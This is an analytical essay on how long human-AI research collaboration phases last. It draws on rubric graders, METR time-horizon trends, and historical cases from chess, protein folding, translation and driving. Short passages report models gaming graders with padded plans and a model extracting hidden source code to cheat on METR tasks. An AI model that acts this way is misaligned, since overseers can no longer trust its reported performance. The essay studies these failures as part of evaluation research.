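*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader built from papers. A language model extracts a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan from each paper. The model in training is given only the goal, while the grader is also given the criteria, which makes grading easier than planning. Machine-learning experts judged 84% of the criteria necessary for a good plan and preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons.

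The weakness is that a model can learn to raise its score without writing better plans. After about 120 training steps, the plans kept scoring higher with the grader used in training, but their scores from a stronger grader stopped improving. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. Wang, Lu and colleagues found another problem in several earlier datasets, where 11.9% to 34.1% of the criteria could be guessed from the question, so a model could earn credit just by paraphrasing it. They cut this share to 3.7% by writing each question from a paper's goal and background and basing the criteria on its methods and experiments.

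Replications let a grader examine research that an agent has carried out. Falck and colleagues removed a results figure from a paper and gave the agent an hour to reproduce the experiment, on a smaller scale if necessary. An AI judge then inspected the code, the record of the work and the original figure, and scored the attempt on its scientific reasoning, its honesty and how well it matched the figure. On a set of deliberately contentious cases, the judge's rankings had a correlation of only 0.19 with those of human experts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the experts' correlation with one another was only 0.30, so much of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task. Replication also doesn't test whether an agent can choose a research question, which is an important part of research.

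Citations could help with that choice. Tong and colleagues trained a model on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and period, to predict which paper in each pair received more citations. Their best version was right 82.7% of the time, and they used it as a judge to train another model to propose research ideas. Real citations take years to accumulate, but the judge can score an idea immediately. Kale and colleagues, who also trained a model with predicted citations, call citations an imperfect signal. Researchers may cite a paper because its topic is fashionable, and a high predicted count doesn't show that an idea is correct.

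None of these graders needed collaboration records, which is good evidence that developers can get some research judgement from other sources. But graders based on papers and citations restore the ceiling that Silver and Sutton want to remove. They score an idea before anyone has tried it, according to what earlier researchers did or valued, so they may penalise a good idea that the field would overlook. This is a serious problem for training superhuman researchers but a much smaller one for training an agent to do ordinary research alone.

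## The case that collaboration phases are common but not required

A laboratory may spend years in a collaboration phase even if it never needs to train a model on records of the collaboration. AI systems become good at some parts of research before others, and organisations take time to change how they work, so people and AI share the research for a while. On this view, a laboratory that deleted all its records would leave the phase at about the same time as one that kept them.

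### Why a partial system comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known argument that partial systems come first. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of a very capable AI is easier to build, so someone will build it first. That version would already transform the economy, so the world would change a great deal before the most capable systems arrived. His test for this, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, is whether the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Even a "slow takeoff", in which the four-year doubling comes first, would be very fast, with growth of about 19% a year.

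Christiano's argument depends on a slightly worse system being only slightly less useful, which is often false of a system that works alone. If an agent handles nine stages of a project and ruins the tenth, the paper is ruined, but the agent's work on the other nine is still useful if a person can do the tenth. Human help can make a partial system useful long before it is useful alone, as in the cross-validation project, so the argument may apply better to collaboration than to autonomous agents.

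Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated that the gap between partial and full automation would last about three years. The gap starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could automate all of them. Davidson measured the size of the gap in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the quality of the algorithms, then divided it by the speed at which effective compute grows.

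In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson explains that most of the analysis assumes capabilities rise continuously as computing grows and algorithms improve. The estimate therefore can't count as evidence that progress will be continuous, but it does show that progress can be continuous and still take only a few years.

### How long the phase lasts

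The same kind of calculation works for research, with task length in place of effective compute. A research project is a set of tasks, from looking up a known result to working out why an experiment failed. The collaboration phase begins when AI can do the first useful task and ends when it can do the last essential one. If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, then:

length of phase = doubling time × log₂(length of hardest task / length of easiest task)

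Suppose the easiest useful task takes a person one hour and the hardest essential task takes one working month, or 167 hours. The horizon then has to double about 7.4 times (log₂ 167) to get from the first to the second. This takes about 30 months if each doubling takes four months, and about 52 months if each takes seven.

The standard measurements of the time horizon come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, while METR records how long they take. METR then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long the professionals took. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50%.

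The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes a person. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also be well above or below 50% on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a person working with it would still have had plenty to do.

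By spring 2026 METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported METR's next round of measurements in November, using much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

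| Hardest essential task | Doublings from one hour | Length at 3.6 months per doubling | Length at 4 months | Length at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 5.3 | 19 months | 21 months | 37 months |
| One working month (167 hours) | 7.4 | 27 months | 30 months | 52 months |
| One working year (2,004 hours) | 11.0 | 39 months | 44 months | 77 months |

The best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes in early 2025. At the current rate, the phase that ends with a month-long task lasts about 27 months, most of which have passed. Going from a week to a month takes about two more doublings, or a little over seven months.

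Making the hardest task twelve times longer adds only about 13 months. The doubling time matters more, and it has fallen by almost half. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. It is now about 110 days. If it keeps falling, the estimates in the table are too long.

The doubling time is also the more reliable of METR's two figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would move the start and end of the phase by about four months without changing its length. When METR (2026) fixed an analysis mistake in March,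 recent horizons fell by up to 20%, which would move the phase by only about a month.

An agent working alone also needs to succeed more than half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports one comparison in which the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon only 3 to 4 hours, a difference of at least two doublings. A person can start working with an AI that fails half the time, because the person can repair its mistakes. If the collaboration phase begins at 50% success but can't end until 80%, it lasts at least seven months longer than the table shows.

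### Why human effort gathers in the remaining tasks

During the phase, the tasks that AI can't do limit how much the whole project speeds up. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. Suppose AI makes 80 hours of a 100-hour project ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 hours. The speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6.

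The 20 hours of work that AI can't yet speed up used to be a fifth of the project and are now about 70% of it. Making the AI's part 100 times faster instead of ten would raise the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8, while halving the human part would raise it to 5.6. Researchers therefore spend most of their time on the remaining tasks, and developers gain most by automating them. If AI makes those tasks ten times faster too, the overall speed-up rises from 3.6 to 10, so the last part of the phase can bring the largest gain.

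METR has looked for this kind of bottleneck at Anthropic, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its findings. Capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

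In the formula, a speed-up of 2 means that AI has made about 56% of the work ten times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could then raise the speed-up only to 2.25, unless it took over more tasks. If Anthropic really has no bottleneck, AI is probably still taking over new tasks. The comparison is rough, because progress in capabilities also depends on computing power and staff. The evidence is also hard to check, because METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

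### Slow institutions

People may stay involved in research long after AI is able to do it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of social transformation to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such limits as fixed, and they ask what prevents computer simulation from replacing some of the testing. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) had already argued that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

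But slow institutions delay the start of a collaboration phase as well as its end. Suppose a hospital takes two years to approve a research assistant that can do one-hour tasks. At 3.6 months per doubling, the length of the tasks AI can do grows about a hundredfold in that time, so a much more capable system is probably on sale by the time the hospital approves the first one. The hospital could therefore skip most of the systems that can do only part of the research. And if a regulator still requires human checks after they have stopped improving the results, people are only supervising the AI, and the collaboration phase is already over.

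AI laboratories have fewer of these delays because they build the models they use and usually don't need a regulator's permission to let one run an experiment on their own computers. The institutional explanation is therefore probably weakest for AI research, where a collaboration phase has to come mostly from the models' uneven abilities.

### Task length and judgement

A task's length is a poor guide to how much judgement it needs. Converting a large program to another language may take a month but involve few hard decisions, while a good researcher may need only a minute to see that an experiment can't answer its question. The phase-length formula doesn't account for this, because it treats a month-long task as a larger version of an hour-long one.

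METR's November tests included some tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

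METR itself expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if OpenAI's internal horizon doubled as fast as the benchmark one, the collaboration phase would end about 18 months later than benchmarks suggest. But Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one, so the delay may be getting longer.

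Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. This supports starting the calculation at one hour, but it can't show that the pattern continues for tasks longer than those in the data.

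Models also sometimes cheat on long tasks. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. A person working with the AI might notice the cheating, so counting these runs as successes makes the end of the collaboration phase look closer than it is.

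### Sudden jumps

A new training method could make AI capable of many research tasks at once. Reinforcement learning works only when a model already succeeds sometimes, so if many research tasks were just short of that point, one improvement could make them all trainable. A method that multiplied the horizon by eight would shorten the collaboration phase by three doublings, or about 11 months.

METR's measurements contain little evidence of such jumps so far. Before 2025, Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Developers did make a large increase, but progress was only somewhat faster than before.

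*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a possible exception. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, roughly twice the usual rate of progress. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true increase could have been anywhere from almost nothing to more than tenfold. By November the horizon was about 40 hours, close to the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast.

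The time horizon can also rise smoothly while particular skills improve suddenly, because METR calculates it from more than a hundred tasks. The collaboration phase ends when AI can do the last essential task, which might be choosing a good research question. AI could learn to do that gradually or all at once, and the steady trend in software tasks is weak evidence about which will happen.

### Waiting for the finished system

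Christiano's argument makes it likely that partial systems will exist, but a laboratory could leave them unused and deploy only a finished autonomous agent.

Competition discourages laboratories from waiting for a fully autonomous agent. Once AI has made 80% of the work ten times faster, a laboratory that doesn't use it needs 3.6 months to do what a rival does in one. But a laboratory loses less by waiting when the collaboration phase is shorter. If a finished agent is seven months away and reorganising a team around a partial one takes six, the team may reasonably keep its current methods.

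Waiting also makes more sense where a mistake can kill someone. But Google's car project showed that a company can go through a collaboration phase itself even if its customers never do.

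## Whether earlier fields passed through a collaboration phase

Chess has the best evidence on collaboration phases, because people and computers played as partners in tournaments for about twenty years. For chess, as for any other field that machines have entered, the useful questions are whether a human and a machine together ever outperformed the machine alone, how long that lasted, and whether the next system was trained on records of that teamwork.

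### Chess from León to freestyle

Garry Kasparov, then the world's top chess player, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, he played six games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov a year later in León, Spain, and each player had an hour on the clock and chess software to consult. The match ended 3–3.

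A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. Kasparov (2010) writes in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the software cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The León match therefore showed that computers could narrow the gap between two people. It couldn't show whether a person improves a computer's play, because no computer played alone.

The "freestyle" tournaments did test that. Entrants could use any combination of people and chess programs (engines), so unaided engines played against human-computer teams, known as centaurs. The main series was the PAL/CSS tournaments, sponsored by the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi. Ozymandias (2019), a player's history of the format, counts eight PAL/CSS tournaments between May 2005 and April 2008, with $132,000 in prizes.

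Teams of humans and computers dominated the first PAL/CSS Freestyle chess tournament. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005). Only one was a machine playing alone, and it lost to a grandmaster who had a weaker computer. Two versions of Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer, also entered, one with 16 processors and the other with 32, but neither reached the quarter-finals.

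Unaided engines did better in later events but still fell short in the final stages. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who took part, reported that in June 2006 three copies of the engine Rybka reached the play-offs alone and none got through. According to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007), a 32-processor machine playing by itself came first among 112 entrants in the main stage of the sixth tournament a year later. Centaurs overtook it in the final. Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports that the winning team was led by Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, and that three more centaurs finished half a point behind.

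### Kasparov's remark about process

Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won the first tournament using three ordinary computers. They were rated about 1,700 and 1,400, far below master level. Kasparov concluded, in an often-quoted line, that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

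Kasparov's remark described one tournament in 2005, in which the semi-finals and final were matches of only four games. People often use it as a general rule that a person with good working habits will always have something to add to a machine. Chow (2010), in *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, replied in the month the essay came out that the example was already dated. The tournament took place two years before Rybka began to dominate computer chess, and Chow wrote that the amount a human could contribute "keeps shrinking".

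The "process" also relied on a lot of chess knowledge, which could not be learned in an afternoon. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), Cramton and Stephen describe how they chose moves. They picked a few candidates, usually three or fewer, from experience or from what the engines agreed on. They explored different lines on separate computers and compared the engines' evaluations when one of them found something promising. They also knew how each engine's evaluations went wrong in certain positions. For the decisive win in the final, Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of practice games and had found a strong sixteenth move in an old correspondence game, in a position that the opening books rated as fine for the opponent. Their low ratings measured how well they played alone at the board, which is a different skill from choosing moves with engines.

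*Playing Chess With the Devil* (Lipton, 2015), a blog post written with the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, uses a puzzle to explain how a weak player could help a much stronger program. Suppose Alice has a program that plays perfectly except in one position, and she doesn't know which. Before each move, she has the program play itself to the end of the game from every position she could move to. If the program's recommended move leads to a loss and another move leads to a win, she plays the other move. The program can make only one mistake, so it can't be wrong about both the move and the games that follow, and Alice can play perfectly without understanding chess.

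The puzzle also suggests why this kind of help doesn't last. A programmer could automate everything Alice does. A reader commented under the post that combining several independent programs usually beats using one, so the fair comparison is between a human choosing among engines and an algorithm choosing among the same engines. None of the freestyle tournaments made that comparison, so some of the centaurs' advantage over single engines may have come from having several engines.

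### Regan's measurements

Tournament results depend on pairings and luck, so Regan examined the moves themselves. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from the PAL/CSS tournaments with 849 by computers from the same years. A performance is one entrant's moves in one event, with a minimum of 100 moves. Of the computer performances, 425 came from international computer tournaments and 424 from long matches that the rating group CEGT ran between engines.

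Regan evaluated every move with a later engine, Stockfish 4, and used three measures. The first was how often a player chose the same move as Stockfish. The second was the average error per move, meaning how much lower the player's move scored than Stockfish's choice. The third adjusted that error for how unbalanced the position was, because players make larger errors when one side is ahead. Regan left out positions where either side led by more than the equivalent of three pawns.

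Freestyle entrants made up half of the sample, so they would have taken about half of the top places if teamwork made no difference. On move matching, they took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On both error measures, they took slightly fewer than half of the top places.

Agreement with Stockfish is an imperfect measure of quality that favors teams consulting several engines. Such teams tend to play moves that engines agree on, which another engine is also most likely to choose. The error measures are closer to quality, but they favor the computers. The computers' good results on these measures came mainly from the CEGT matches, where each engine had two hours for its first 40 moves. Freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus a few seconds per move. The freestyle sample also covers whole tournaments, so it includes the engines that entered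 alone.

Regan's data suggest that human help visibly changed which moves the human-computer teams played and let them roughly keep up with computers that had more time. The data don't show that the average team played much better chess than the average engine.

### When human help stopped mattering

The last detailed count of games between centaurs and engines playing alone comes from a 2014 online tournament with 30 invited players. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reported the results after 18 of 29 rounds. The centaurs had won 24 of 96 such games, drawn 59 and lost 13, a score of 55.7%. That corresponds to an advantage of about 40 points on the Elo scale, which chess uses to rate players. For comparison, Lipton put the best engines of the time more than 200 points above the best humans.

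Even this small lead is uncertain, because with only 96 games the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, enough to include an even score. The centaurs also played White, which moves first, in 54 of the games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with equal colours they would have scored about 54%. Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from the opening and almost vanished if they gained nothing there.

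Better hardware could make up for the lack of a human partner. One private engine, running on machines with many processors, played the centaurs in 30 of the 96 games, winning four, losing four and drawing 22. The centaurs scored about 58% against the other engines.

Human players could also do harm. In one game between two centaurs, Black's engines rated a winning queen move as a draw, and Black trusted them and chose a quiet endgame instead. When Nickel later tested the position, Stockfish took three minutes to find the win, and Houdini, another leading engine, took well over an hour. The opponent had seen the move on a different engine while Black was still thinking.

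Estimates of when the collaboration phase in chess ended differ by about a decade. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in a comment reposted in avturchin (2018), *Gwern about centaurs*, thought that the centaur era "lasted barely a decade" and would have been shorter if anyone had still been seriously researching computer chess. Lipton wrote in 2015 that human-computer teams had been better "at least until recently". The mathematician and chess master Olle Häggström, in Häggström (2026), *On chess and mathematics*, dates the end of centaur chess to the late 2010s. The newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge* dates it to 2020.

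In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, people seem to have contributed for longer. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards, who had won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes a game in which the engines of the time recommended a line that won a pawn. Edwards saw that the resulting endgame was a draw, because the opponent could block the position, and had prepared a different move that led to a winning endgame further ahead than the engines could calculate. Edwards says that such wins were possible until around 2021, when engines based on neural networks took over.

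In the next championship, Häggström reports, 17 players were due to play 136 games. One player died during the event and forfeited ten, and the other 126 games all ended in draws, which left ten players sharing first place. This is strong evidence that differences between the humans no longer mattered, but weaker evidence that the humans added nothing, because no engine played alone. *Talking modern correspondence chess*, a ChessBase article, claims that correspondence centaurs still made discoveries that no engine could match, but it was promoting a database of their games.

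People disagree about how long the phase lasted partly because they start counting at different points. Human-computer teams could beat an unaided human once programs became good at tactics, which had happened by the 1998 match in León. But the highest-rated engine didn't pass the highest-rated human until 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The phase lasted between 8 and 23 years, depending on the starting point, how much time players had and the estimate of when it ended. Nobody can settle the question now because the tests mostly stopped. Ozymandias counts only three sponsored tournaments worth mentioning after 2008, the last of them in 2017.

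Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so its training data included neither centaur games nor human ones. In December 2017 it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses (The Ringer, 2018). Stockfish got a neural network in 2020, which its developers trained on positions that engines had scored.

Teamwork may have influenced engines through the people who built them. Rajlich won two freestyle titles while developing Rybka and could have noticed weaknesses to fix. The "unaided" engines in these tournaments also started each game from opening books that people had prepared. But neither example involved training a system on records of collaboration, and the strongest system of 2017 didn't need a developer with freestyle experience or a prepared opening book.

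### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the chain. In 2008 researchers at the University of Washington released Foldit, an online game in which players fold a protein on screen. The program Rosetta makes small adjustments and scores the result by its estimated energy, since natural proteins usually settle into a low-energy shape.

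In *Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game* (2010), Cooper, Khatib and colleagues gave players ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. The players did better than Rosetta's automatic method on five and about equally well on three. They were especially good when a predicted structure had to get worse before it could get better, for instance when they had to pull apart and move a large part of the chain. The automatic method tended to get stuck at such points. A year later, players produced a model of an enzyme from a monkey virus that helped scientists work out its structure after more than ten years of failed attempts.

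The players also left records of their strategies, which they could save as small programs, called recipes, that other players copied and improved. In *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players* (2011), Khatib and colleagues compared the most popular recipe with a then-unpublished method that Rosetta's scientists had developed over the same period, and found the two strikingly similar. The records therefore contained a valuable method, but the scientists had arrived at a similar one without them.

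AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that transformed the field in 2020, didn't learn from Foldit either. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had measured over several decades, and on the system's own predictions for about 350,000 further protein sequences (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, 2021). In the terms used here, AlphaFold learned from synthetic data and records of human work.

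Protein structure prediction had a collaboration phase of about a decade, but the phase for its most successful system, AlphaFold, ended within months. DeepMind entered AlphaFold as a human team in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest in predicting unpublished structures, and its staff intervened on some difficult proteins. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (2021) reports that they then improved the system until it did equally well without their help.

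### Translation

Translation shows that a partial system can exist for a long time before working with it is worthwhile. In 1966 a US government committee known as ALPAC reviewed early machine translation and found that post-editing, in which a translator corrects the machine's output, took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation. Translators worked better without the machine, so this was not yet a collaboration phase.

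By the 2010s, machine translation had improved enough to help professional translators. In *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, Green, Heer and Manning (2013) had professionals translate from English into Arabic, French and German, both from scratch and by correcting machine output. Correcting machine output was faster and gave better translations. This collaboration phase has no single end date. Travellers reading a menu stopped needing a translator's corrections years ago, while courts and drug companies still have good reasons to pay for them.

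Machine translation systems were trained mainly on translations that people had produced without AI. The statistical systems of the 2000s used large collections of them, including United Nations and European Parliament documents, and the neural systems that replaced them used the same sort of data.

Some corrections became training data. Google launched a free editing tool for translators in 2009 and said its translation system would learn from their corrections. Researchers also trained separate programs to imitate post-editors. Chatterjee, Negri and colleagues tested such programs in *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing*, measuring how much of a translation a person would still have to change. The best program reduced that share by 6.2 percentage points for the output of an older statistical system but only 0.4 points for that of a neural one.

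The neural system's translations were better to begin with, and the programs had fewer corrections to learn from. But the result also suggests a general weakness in collaboration records. A correction records what was wrong with a particular machine's output, and it loses much of its value when a better machine stops making that mistake. Records of someone helping a 2026 research agent get past eight rows of zeros might go out of date in the same way. An ordinary translation by a good translator doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on a machine's output.

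### Driving

Google and Tesla made opposite choices about whether customers should share the driving with the car. In its 2012 freeway trial, Google told employees to keep watching the road, but they soon trusted the car too much. Cameras recorded one person turning round to search the back seat for a laptop while the car was going 65 miles per hour, and Google later disclosed that another had fallen asleep. As a result, Google gave up on a driver-assistance product.

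The joint work continued out of customers' sight. Trained test drivers sat in Google's cars for years and took over when the software was about to make a mistake. Engineers then replayed many of these takeovers in simulation to see what the car would have done without the driver and to fix the cause. The records of these takeovers are full collaboration records because they contain both the machine's behaviour and the human's correction.

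Waymo, as the project is now called, also used recordings of ordinary driving. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained a network to imitate about 60 days' worth of good human driving. They found that imitation alone was not enough, because a network trained only on good driving couldn't recover from a small error. They had to add synthetic examples in which the car drifted out of position or hit something.

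Tesla began its collaboration phase on public roads in 2015, when it released Autopilot to customers. It has since collected data from their cars, both when they drive normally and when they correct the software. This gave Tesla far more data than a small fleet of test cars could provide. But the inattention that worried Google is a problem among customers too, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks that drivers are paying attention.

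Google's approach produced an autonomous service before Tesla's did. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and in February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Tesla started carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee on board to monitor the car, and began some rides without one in January 2026. The system it was then selling to car owners still required them to supervise it.

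The comparison is an imperfect test of the value of collaboration records, because Waymo's cars use laser sensors and detailed maps, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras and wants its cars to drive almost anywhere, which is harder. It still shows that a huge amount of supervised driving was neither necessary nor sufficient for an early lead. Waymo gained its lead with much less, supervised by people it had trained to pay attention.

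### What the fields have in common

| Field | Did human and machine together beat the machine alone? | How long did this last? | Did records of the teamwork train the next system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes in the tournaments of 2005–2008, and perhaps narrowly in 2014 | Between 8 and 23 years, depending on the definition | No. AlphaZero learned by playing itself |
| Go | Possibly | A year at most, in Gwern Branwen's estimate | No. The strongest programs learned by playing themselves |
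| Protein structure prediction | Yes, on some difficult proteins | About a decade | No. AlphaFold learned from measured structures and its own predictions |
| Translation | Yes, where accuracy matters | Decades, with no clear end | Partly, but most of the data were ordinary human translations |
| Driving | Yes, if the human pays attention | About 11 years at Google before its public driverless service; more than 10 at Tesla | Partly, together with recordings of ordinary driving and synthetic examples |

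Every field in the table had some sort of collaboration phase, though the one in Go was so short that it hardly counts. This fits the view that such phases are common. But AlphaZero and AlphaFold disprove the data claim that training on collaboration records is always necessary, because both worked without it.

Five cases are far too few to establish that every field passes through a collaboration phase. Even if these fields were a random sample, finding a phase in all five would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with as many as 45% of all fields having no phase (since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05). The sample is also far from random, because writers are more likely to discuss fields that had a phase. They remember chess because a world champion lost and then invented a new form of the game. Nobody writes about a collaboration phase for pocket calculators, because people could never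 improve a calculator's multiplication.

Selection also works in the other direction, because a list of fields that machines have taken over leaves out those where people and machines kept working together, such as weather forecasting. Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) cites US National Weather Service records in which human forecasters improved on the computer's rain forecasts by about 25%. That advantage had stayed about the same for decades while the computers got better, although chess alone would suggest that it should have shrunk.

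Games are also unusually easy for machines to learn without people, as AlphaGo Zero showed. When a reader objected that Branwen couldn't generalise from such games to all human work, Branwen answered that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had made the same generalisation when human-machine teams still had the advantage in chess. The objection holds against both sides, because chess can't show either that people will always have a role in research or that they will lose it within ten or twenty years.

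Whether a field needs records of human-AI collaboration may depend on the kind of feedback available. Chess and Go didn't need them because the rules settle who won, and protein structure prediction didn't because developers could compare each attempt with a laboratory measurement. Translation and driving have no such test, since a sentence has many good translations and a drive without a crash may still have been a bad one. Developers in those two fields did use people's corrections, but always alongside other sources. Five cases are weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, research with a reliable automatic check, such as proving theorems, should need collaboration records least.

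## Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Mathematics is a good field for testing that prediction because proofs can be checked automatically and reliably, and AI went from helping with proofs to producing them alone within a year. The steps are also easy to date because most of the important proofs came with some account of how people and models found them.

### The sequence of events

- 20 November 2025: OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025) described scientists working with the model. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke were stuck on the last step of an old problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős, and GPT-5 gave them the idea they needed to finish. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 didn't solve scientific problems autonomously and that expert "oversight remains essential". In the same month Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, wrote that models were not yet likely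 to supply the main idea for a hard problem.
- 20 May 2026: An unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made about distances between points nearly 80 years earlier. OpenAI (2026) called it the first prominent open problem, central to a subfield, that AI had solved autonomously. Gowers called it "a milestone in AI mathematics".
- Summer 2026: OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. In July the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used AI to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known conjecture in algebra, as Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, recounts.
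- August 2026: Anthropic's model Claude made progress towards the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 places the important zeros of a function, the zeta function, on a single line, and those zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Claude proved that at least 67.2% of them are on the line, where the previous best figure was 41.6%.
- 8 September 2026: OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.
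- 6 October 2026: OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems.
- 26 October 2026: OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus.
- 20 November 2026: Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude.

### Who did what

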